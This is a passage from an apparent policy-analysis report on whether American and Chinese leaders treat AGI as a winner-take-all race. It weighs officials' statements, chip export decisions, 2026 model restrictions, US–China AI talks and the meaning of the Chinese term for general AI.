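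Bessent's strongest statement came in September, at an event hosted by Breitbart, a right-wing news site. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", and that there would be "no day after tomorrow". News organisations worded the condition differently. Breitbart's headline used "pull ahead", while Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, wrote of China winning the race. If Bessent meant that any Chinese lead would be fatal, then even a narrow one would let China shut America out, but if he meant only a lead that keeps growing, a close second place might be tolerable.

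The timing of the remarks suggests other motives as well. Gonzalez notes that they came weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, and that another cabinet member criticised Chinese companies at about the same time. States were also restricting data centres at a record pace, and Trump had been using similar warnings against people who wanted to limit construction. On 16 September, about a week after the Breitbart event, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China in talks that weekend.

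Bessent again cited bargaining power in an interview with Axios on 2 October. *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reports him saying that the United States could not lose its lead because it would lose leverage in negotiations with China. When the interviewer mentioned that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, he replied, "They should slow down", and compared them to Hannibal Lecter, the fictional murderer, begging someone to stop him. This was probably a taunt, but it is hard to imagine him saying it if he thought that a few lost months could end American independence. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports the administration's plan for incident warnings from the same interview.

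In November, Bessent gave a prepared speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, an audience that favours engagement. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that he stressed "keeping human judgement firmly in command of the technology" but made no commitment to slow down. He does not define winning in any of these remarks. His explanations refer to computing power and bargaining strength, and are consistent with him fearing a Chinese lead but not having decided whether AGI would make it permanent.

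### Trump on beating China

Trump has consistently wanted the United States to lead in AI but has been vague about why. "We're leading China by a lot," he said on 21 January 2026. *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true because experts measured the lead in months. In May he postponed an executive order that asked companies to share advanced models with the government before release. He told reporters that he did not want to put the American lead at risk (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, so his worry about the lead did not weigh very heavily against other considerations.

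Trump took a harder line in September, when several heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, though *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that he did not oppose some guardrails. The next day he wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026). *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) counted this as his third rejection of calls for safety regulation in three days.

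That month Trump also said that he had no fear of AI threatening humanity's existence and that superiority over China and other countries mattered most. This report cites the remark only from a Russian paraphrase in Vesti.az's *Бессент сравнил руководителей ИИ-компаний с Ганнибалом Лектером*, which relays the state news agency TASS, so his exact words may have been milder. In substance, the remark agrees with everything else he said in September. In it he expressed confidence about control and a strong wish to be first, but did not say what being first would bring.

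In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, Douthat, who had earlier asked Vance about a pause, asked Trump whether America should accept AI's risks to keep its lead over China. Trump answered that the dangers were manageable, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he did not want regulation to leave the country in "a deep second position". Someone who thought that small leads grow until nobody can catch up would fear a shallow second position almost as much. The word "deep" is therefore evidence that Trump does not think this, but weak evidence, because he speaks loosely.

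The softer tone also had an obvious political explanation. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that the interview followed the midterm elections, at a time when Americans were objecting to data centres and asking for stricter regulation. Her comments appear in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* (环球时报), which also includes Trump's description of the race as one between two countries with no other rival. People could accept that description whether or not they believe AGI is strategically decisive, because it is about who is competing.

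### What "super intelligence" means

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it (Slashdot, *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Four days later the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

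The executive order of 29 September applied the name "SI" to everything officials used to call AI. It kept the existing legal definition, under which a spam filter counts. This suggests the name is only a label. If it expressed a belief that machines will soon surpass people, officials would probably reserve it for the most advanced systems, define it accordingly, and perhaps create a programme to build them. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), posted on 19 November, carries a site menu that lists "Lead the World in SI" among the top priorities and links it to a general page on technology and innovation. The same menu still has an entry for AI.gov.

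Trump had also wanted a more flattering name for over a year before he chose this one. At the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025, he complained about the word "artificial", said he wanted to change it, and called the technology "genius". He could therefore have chosen the new name because it was flattering, without having a theory of superintelligence.

Some evidence supports the other reading. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, writes that Trump has taken to saying "superior intelligence", which ranks the technology above people and echoes how many AI executives talk. Trump met technology chiefs on the day he signed the order, so he had heard how they talk. In mid-October he urged that the technology not become too super, according to a report by the Russian state outlet RT, which gives the phrase in translation (*Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком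 супер»*, 2026). He was treating "super" as a matter of degree, and the remark hints at unease about control that is missing from his September statements.

Opinion writers disagree about how far such beliefs extend. Cash takes the new vocabulary seriously and reads it as a claim about an intelligence that only the president can guard. A Daily Caller News Foundation commentary compares the idea that superintelligence is easy to control, and that China wants it, to the domino theory that helped take America into Vietnam. It suggests that the truth about both governments is more boring.

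The renaming appears to be only a change in wording. Trump's unscripted remarks suggest that he also thinks AI could become extraordinarily powerful, but they don't show that he has a settled view of how that would affect the balance of power.

Sorted by belief, the executive branch's statements are uneven.

| Belief | Statements that point towards it | Statements that point away |
|---|---|---|
| Attainability | Trump's worry that AI could become too super | Vance in Paris: AI will never replace human beings |
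| Nearness | None gives a date for AGI | Krishnan: imminent AGI is a distraction |
| Compounding | Bessent, if he meant that China might "pull away" | Sacks: the leading models are clustering |
| Exclusion | Vance on being "enslaved"; Bessent's "game over" | Bessent on the lead as leverage in talks |
| Conversion | The Action Plan's economic and military benefits | Sullivan: the best models can lose to faster adopters |
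| Control | Trump: the dangers are manageable | Biden on safeguards |

Of the beliefs about AGI considered here, the one with the least support in American leaders' public statements is that it is near. This weakens the view that Washington is preparing for AGI within a few years. Bessent and Vance express a fear of losing far more clearly than they explain how winning would work. Officials may hold private views that they have no reason to announce.

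### Congress

Members of Congress agree more about China than about AGI. At the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, on 25 June 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana called the contest "a moral race for our country". Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that AI could "create superpowers", with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Both Republicans were arguing for laws to keep American AI chips out of China.

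Mast gave a more precise account of why a lead matters than anyone in the cabinet. He said a country whose model finds software flaws six days before its rival's can use that time to repair them, while a country six days behind may be attacked through them. Turning a lead into an advantage in this way requires neither AGI nor a growing lead. The advantage is also temporary, because the other side eventually finds the same flaws. According to *JUST IN* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks and Mast described an "indefinite race", which is hard to reconcile with a single decisive breakthrough.

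Some legislators worry more about losing control of AI. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for risks including loss of human control. The senators treat superintelligence as a serious possibility, yet their bill would require American companies to have their systems tested before release. That December Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, went further and called for a moratorium on new data centres. A legislator who believed that the first country to reach AGI would rule the rest could support a moratorium only if China stopped too, or if the technology itself seemed the greater danger.

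The most explicit language about superintelligence in congressional documents often comes from outsiders. Beall (2025), a witness before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called the contest "a race toward artificial superintelligence" and "humanity against time and our own creation". The proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI likewise came from an advisory commission. Members have heard such testimony, but Mast doubts that many have absorbed it. He said that Congress's lack of understanding of AI was a major obstacle to his own bill. "If they can't comprehend it," he said of his colleagues, "they can't comprehend the threats."

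## What American policy choices suggest

If American leaders held the winner-take-all view, they would keep advanced chips from China almost regardless of the consequences, pay for a crash programme to build AGI, guard the leading laboratories and keep their strongest models out of foreign hands. They would also avoid any agreement with China that slowed American work, unless inspectors could confirm that China was slowing down too. Since 2022, American governments have done some of these things and reversed some of those within months.

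### Chip sales

Decisions about chip exports to China are the most useful evidence. Allowing more exports increases sales for Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, but also adds to China's compute, the hardware that trains and runs AI models.

| Date | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration bars sales of the best AI chips to China | Nvidia can still sell slower versions |
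| October 2023 | It tightens the limits | Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20, to fit them |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Buyers worldwide would need licences, with stricter terms for some countries |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July–August 2025 | It agrees to grant the licences | The government takes 15% of the revenue |
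| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the more powerful H200 | The government takes 25% |
| January 2026 | Officials begin judging H200 applications case by case | Sellers must meet security conditions |
| November 2026 | The administration restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Chips for data centres that serve them on a large scale need a licence |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to add a ban on the best chips to the annual defence bill | The ban lasts at least 18 months and leaves out the H200 |

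The Biden administration came closest to acting as the winner-take-all view predicts. In September 2022, weeks before the first chip export controls, Jake Sullivan said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as computing, and that America needed as large a lead as possible. But the first rule still allowed the sale of slower chips to China, and DeepSeek later trained a leading model on about 2,000 of them.

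The AI Diffusion Rule went much further. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of some models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Someone who expected AGI to be decisive would want both. But Biden's administration risked little by issuing the rule in his last days in office, because his successor was left to face the protests from industry and allies. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it.

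The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20, since it is more than six times as powerful by the measure of processing power in American export rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, notes that it is still a generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's main line of chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 sales to China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that exports would not reduce the supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures, and that the chips had passed independent testing in the United States.

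In November 2026 Brian Mast published normally confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

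The quantities were substantial. At 40% of their rated speed, 75,000 H200s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly 12 times what the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the government's quarter of the revenue from all the approved sales would come to about $6.6 billion, which is less than the federal government spends in half a day. Nobody who expected AGI soon, and expected the winner to rule the loser, would approve the sales for that money alone.

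Few of the chips reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was partly responsible. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it admitted the first deliveries only in August and required each buyer to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Chips then piled up in Hong Kong, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling them to China. The approvals are still better evidence of American beliefs than the deliveries, because American officials approved the exports when they could not count on Beijing to block them.

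### Why Washington sold the chips

Trade bargaining explains the H20 decision fairly well. Washington agreed to the sales in July 2025, while it was trying to get China to resume exports of rare-earth magnets, and both Scott Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, connected the two. Trade bargaining explains the H200 decision less well. When Reuters reported in May 2026 that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the chip, Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Bessent was in charge of the economic talks, so he would presumably have been told about the licences if they had been a bargaining tool.

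Some officials also wanted to keep China dependent on American chips. Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a related argument to Congress in December 2026, that shutting out American suppliers could help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei gain scale. But dependence is useful only if Washington has time to exploit it. If AGI were two years away and decisive, China would get the compute when it mattered most, and America's later power to cut off supplies would be of little use. The argument makes much more sense if the contest lasts decades.

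Lobbying clearly mattered too. Stanciuc, citing The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, writes that Trump approved the H200 after intense lobbying by Huang. The same report says that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, sometimes over other departments' objections. In November 2026 Huang resigned over an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, and the board reinstated him at Trump's urging. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, said Huang had told lawmakers that the administration asked Nvidia for a donation towards the White House ballroom.

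Lobbying weakens the H200 decision as evidence, because a president can make an exception for a favoured company without thinking hard about AGI. The decision is still some evidence, though, because a lobbyist would find it very difficult to persuade a president who thought the sale might end American independence.

### The tightening of late 2026

The scandal also exposed a large gap in the controls. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's latest chips, but they could use them remotely in data centres abroad. On 15 November 2026 BIS announced a rule to close the gap. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 760 H200s. The clusters that train frontier models are far larger. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,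 Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies.

Restricting sales to five friendly countries is expensive, so the rule is evidence that officials want to limit China's compute. Its timing makes it weaker evidence of what they believe about AGI. The administration had tolerated remote access for almost two years, and acted within days of Huang's resignation, when Congress was preparing to act itself. BIS (2026) says in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which agencies rarely say about their own regulations. The statement suggests that departments disagreed, and that the looser policy before November had not been a single considered strategy.

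Bessent's conduct that month is hard to reconcile with his warning in September that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. Asked about a bipartisan bill to restrict chip sales, he said, "I don't think we need the legislation" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). He wanted officials to enforce the existing rules instead, and a few days later he said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. He may have wanted to keep the president free to negotiate, but someone who meant the September warning literally would probably have welcomed a law that also bound later presidents.

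Congressional leaders agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Trump may have to bargain because the defence bill has to pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The main export-control bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), but officials could still approve sales of the next-best chip, the H200, case by case. A government unsure whether AGI is strategically decisive might choose a partial ban like this.

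### The proposed Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first. Leaders of both parties in Congress appoint its twelve members. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence. It asked Congress for multi-year contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's suppliers a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which would require them to fill the project's orders before others.

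With this proposal, an official body asked the state to act on the winner-take-all view. Granting a DX rating would have been especially strong evidence that the government held that view, because other military programmes would have had to wait for parts. Congress did not act on the proposal. More than a year later, in the defence act it passed in December 2025, it told the Pentagon to set up the committee that will study AGI and report by January 2027. If Congress expected AGI to settle the contest within a few years, it would be unlikely to wait two years for a study.

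Trump himself invoked the Manhattan Project in an executive order of 24 November 2025. The order launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme, and called it comparable to the wartime project in urgency and ambition. The wartime project built a weapon, while the department's stated goal for the Genesis Mission is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department is linking the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for science and automate experiments. The order lists fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and does not mention AGI.

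The initial funding was also modest. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, including a shared computing platform, scientific models and automated laboratories. That is about 1% of the cost of the original Manhattan Project, which was roughly $35 billion in today's money. The comparison excludes the existing supercomputers the mission uses and its partnerships with companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the whole programme is consistent with the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, because it applies AI across many branches of science.

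Two objections weaken this evidence. Private companies were already spending far more on frontier AI than Congress was likely to provide, so a president who wanted the United States to reach AGI first might have left the work to them. A government might also avoid an open crash programme for fear of provoking China to sabotage it or start its own. Neither objection explains the chip sales, because a president relying on private companies to win a decisive race would still have had good reason to stop them from selling chips to China.

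### Restrictions on American models

In June 2026 the administration began to control who could use the strongest American models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model met the threshold for government review, according to Reddy in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order allowed officials up to 30 days with a model before release and stated that it created no licensing requirement. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, which calls the result a win for the officials most worried about safety and a loss for David Sacks's side.

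The voluntary system was short-lived. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted users (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). OpenAI added that it did not want this to become the long-term default.

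Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice. Think tanks that seldom agree had already reached the same view. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system de facto licensing, and the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but has not published it, so outsiders cannot check which capabilities it treats as dangerous or whether it addresses AGI.

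These restrictions appear to be the best American evidence for the winner-take-all view. Officials who had promised not to regulate AI interfered with two of the country's most important companies, and in Anthropic's case the measure was aimed at foreigners. RANE argues that the restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. An administration that judged success only by market share, as Sacks and Sriram Krishnan proposed in 2025, would not have imposed the restrictions.

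Fear of cyberattacks explains the restrictions at least as well. The order was about cyber capabilities, and it came soon after Mythos alarmed the Treasury and the banks. A model that finds flaws in banking software is dangerous in the wrong hands whether or not it is a step towards AGI. The order also restricted only release, which did little to slow the race to AGI because a company could keep using a finished model for its own research while the public waited. If the 30-day review had stopped research too, it would have used up a sixth of a six-month lead.

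Some observers doubt that officials feared the models much. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over limits on the military use of Claude. That may have been one motive, but it cannot explain why OpenAI faced similar treatment two weeks later. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) presents the June order as typical of a president who prefers personal discretion to fixed rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. A preference for discretion would explain the treatment of both companies without assuming that officials held any belief about AGI.

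The record on securing the laboratories is even weaker. Besides restricting remote access, the November chip rule formally removed the export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. Officials who believed AGI would be decisive would have done the opposite. The change had little practical effect because the older rule was not being enforced, but keeping the category would have had almost no downside. The feud with Anthropic is ambiguous evidence. The government wanted Claude for military work without the company's restrictions, but fighting with a leading laboratory is a strange way to protect a project if officials think the country's survival depends on it.

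### Talks with Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. In Beijing in May, American and Chinese delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. CBS News reports that in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to a channel for handling AI incidents but produced no major breakthroughs. The White House said the countries had also established a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

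Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". American officials also described an understanding about military decisions, but neither government put it in writing.

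None of this would slow either country down. Even a government that held the winner-take-all view could accept an incident channel, just as Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. The White House was also careful to keep its commitments small. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Only a verifiable agreement to limit training or deployment would distinguish between the hypotheses. A government that held the winner-take-all view would find such an agreement far too risky or, if it mainly worried about losing control of AI, urgently necessary.

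Bessent has argued since at least May that China will talk only because America is ahead. He told CNBC that month that he did not expect there would be talks if China led. Chinese commentators also explain the talks in a way that flatters their own side. Asia Times (2026) reports their view that Washington asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

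Recent events cannot settle the question directly, because America has led throughout and nobody has seen how China would behave if it were ahead. But some details fit Bessent's account poorly. The United States proposed the incident alert system, and Bessent worked on it before the September summit, so the leading country wanted this agreement at least as much as its rival did. He had also predicted in May that Washington would write American practices and values into the rules and then roll them out to the world, but the September agreement contained no such rules.

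Nuclear history also does not support a simple rule about whether a lead brings a rival to negotiate or convinces it to catch up first. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, which would have preserved the American advantage while the control system was being set up. The two countries began negotiating limits on long-range missiles in 1969, when the Soviets were close to catching up.

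China may have had other reasons to talk. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, American leverage comes from chips and access to the American market as much as from better models. That gives Washington a reason to preserve its lead even if AGI never proves strategically decisive.

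### A tally of the choices

| American choice | Winner-take-all view | General-purpose-technology view | Unsure, and insuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the best chips since 2022 | Fits | Fits, given their military uses | Fits |
| Approving the H200 | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |
| Allowing remote access until November 2026 | Fits badly | Fits | Fits badly |
| Declining to fund a crash programme | Fits only if private companies suffice | Fits | Fits |
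| Funding the Genesis Mission | Too small and too broad | Fits | Fits |
| Restricting models in June 2026 | Fits | Fits if the fear was cyberattacks | Fits |
| Deleting the control on model weights | Fits badly | Fits | Fits badly |
| Opening a dialogue and incident channel | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The approval of H200 sales to China deserves the most weight, because it gave China something valuable when officials could easily have kept refusing. Trump is unlikely to have been acting on a firm belief that AGI was near and would be decisive when he approved the sale in December 2025. The choices of late 2026 are harder to interpret. The government may have tightened the rules on remote access because it was taking AGI more seriously, or because a scandal had embarrassed it. Congress has been stricter than the president about chips, but it did not adopt the crash programme that its own advisers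 recommended. It seems more determined to keep compute from China than to have the American state build AGI first.

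## What Chinese leaders and Party texts say about AGI

Xi Jinping often speaks about AI but has said very little in public about AGI. The direct evidence from China's top leadership is mainly one sentence from a 2023 Politburo meeting and one clause in the 2026 Five-Year Plan. The rest is inference from what leaders say about AI in general and from articles by people below them. How to interpret this evidence depends heavily on how much authority each text carries and on what the Chinese term for AGI means.

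### How Party texts rank

Chinese officials treat texts from senior leaders as instructions and study the wording closely. The Party calls an approved phrase a *tifa* (提法), and lower officials repeat it until their superiors change it. Drafters spend months negotiating the most authoritative texts, so a phrase in a Five-Year Plan has survived objections from many departments, though it may be there only because one ministry wanted it.

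| Text, from highest authority to lowest | Who stands behind it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches and Central Committee decisions | The top leader, or about 200 senior officials | Xi's emphasis changes with the audience |
| Politburo readouts | The two dozen most senior leaders | A few sentences stand for hours of discussion |
| Five-Year Plans and State Council opinions | The Party leadership and the cabinet | Most ministries get something they asked for |
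| Articles in the central Party press | Editors who answer to the Central Committee | The byline matters: an article by Xi ranks with his speeches |
| Ministers' articles and ministry papers | One ministry | The ministry has its own interests |
| Scholars' essays and interviews | The author | They show what editors will print |

In Chinese policy texts, the verb often matters as much as the noun that follows it. When planners tell officials to "accelerate" (加快) something, they expect results soon. When they say "attach importance to" (重视), they are asking officials to pay attention to it, and "explore" (探索) usually means that nobody yet knows how to do it.

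A statement's value as evidence depends on its audience as well as its rank. Xi's speeches to foreign ministers rank highest, but Politburo study sessions are often better evidence because the leaders are addressing one another. However, the Party edits the accounts it publishes of these sessions.

### The dispute over *tongyong rengong zhineng*

*Tongyong* (通用) means "general" or "in general use", and *rengong zhineng* (人工智能) means "artificial intelligence". Observers disagree about whether Chinese officials who use the whole phrase mean human-level AI or AI with many uses.

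William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown's CSET, think the phrase simply means AGI. They told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised the English term in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the same concept. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misread "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

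Costigan and Webster (2026), in *Forum*, asked specialists what stood out in the new Five-Year Plan, and two of them translated the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* differently. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote that the planners wanted to explore "artificial general intelligence". Costigan translated the term as "general-purpose" AI and argued that it describes how widely people can use a tool, whereas American definitions emphasise resemblance to human intelligence. Local officials have used the term in Costigan's sense. In May 2023 the Beijing city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, most of which concerned computing power, training data and uses for large language models.

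Other Chinese usage supports Hannas and Chang. Chinese has a separate term for a general-purpose technology, *tongyong mudi jishu* (通用目的技术), which Yang Jianlei (2026) applied to AI in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party theory magazine. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, has also printed a definition of AGI close to the American one. It appeared in a January 2026 dialogue on superintelligence between the paper's commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng defines AGI as an information-processing tool that "approaches or reaches the level of human intelligence".

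Hannas and Chang are probably right about how scientists use the phrase. It is harder to tell what officials mean, since a drafter can choose an ambiguous term so that a laboratory director and a provincial industry bureau can both read it as covering their own work. *What is AGI*, a post on the blog Geopolitechs, reports that Chinese academics and executives often mean different things by AGI, and that even single companies have no agreed definition. Zhu Song-Chun, for example, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, says most company people who talk about it are using the word to raise funds. He regards his own "Tong Tong", a simulated child that learns household tasks, as the first real AGI agent.

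Hannas and Chang go further and say that both countries are "talking the same endgame". The translation does not support so strong a claim. Zeng accepts the definition of AGI as human-level AI and still calls it a tool with broad applications. He is alarmed only by superintelligence, which he describes as life-like and harder to control. Someone with his views could want AGI for its uses and hope that nobody builds anything stronger.

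### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Those who think the plan set AGI as a goal can cite its call for China to build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI and its list of research topics, which included mathematical models and theories for data-driven general AI, using the disputed Chinese term.

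AGI research is the last item in a list under one of the plan's eight branches of basic theory. The plan's numerical targets were for the size of the AI industry, whose core businesses were to be worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030. If the government had made AGI its goal, it would probably have set a date for it, or at least a test of whether researchers had reached it. Large states fund research on most ideas that their scientists take seriously, and the plan treats AGI as one such topic among dozens. The plan also predates every modern language model, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think now.

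### The Politburo in 2023 and 2025

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo held its regular spring meeting on the economy. In the readout, it called on officials to "attach importance to the development of general AI" (重视通用人工智能发展), foster innovation and guard against risks. No higher-ranking Chinese text has since used the term so directly.

The Politburo's readout listed general AI among new sources of growth, right after a sentence about electric cars, charging points and energy storage. That placement suggests that the leaders were thinking of the kind of model that had just made ChatGPT famous. They had heard larger claims, though. In March, at the annual session of China's main political advisory body, Zhu had proposed giving AGI the status that China once gave its nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. The Politburo discussed the subject within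 weeks, in much milder terms.

Two years later, on 25 April 2025, the Politburo devoted a study session to AI. Xi told his colleagues to rely on China's own strength and to "emphasise application" (突出应用导向). He wanted to apply the "new whole-nation system", the Party's name for concentrating national resources on a task, to advanced chips and basic software. He also said AI brought risks never seen before, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

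The published account does not mention AGI. This omission deserves more weight than most because Xi was speaking to the leadership about AI and setting priorities. But the account covers only his remarks. The leaders also heard and discussed a lecture by the computer scientist Zheng Nanning, and the public does not know whether AGI came up.

Xi wanted to use the whole-nation system, which the Party associates with the atomic bomb, for chips. That association could be read as support for the winner-take-all view, but a country cut off from the best foreign chips needs its own for hospitals and car factories as much as for AGI.

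### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on AI Plus, the national programme for adopting AI. The key phrase was AI's "broad and deep integration" (广泛深度融合) with every industry and field. Planners wanted adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The translation-blog post *2026* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the programme as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life.

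These targets are for the use of AI, and they are the clearest official measure of what the leadership wants from it. The opinions do not mention AGI. They read almost like an application of Jeffrey Ding's theory that adoption decides which nations rise, though Chinese planners had their own reasons for wanting adoption, including slow growth and an ageing workforce.

Science and technology is the first of the six areas of AI Plus, and Cowhig's summary of that area includes automated research and development. A leader who expected AI to speed up its own improvement would also put research first. The opinions don't link the priority on research to that expectation, but a programme for the wide use of AI can include most of what a believer in AGI would want.

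### The Five-Year Plan of 2026

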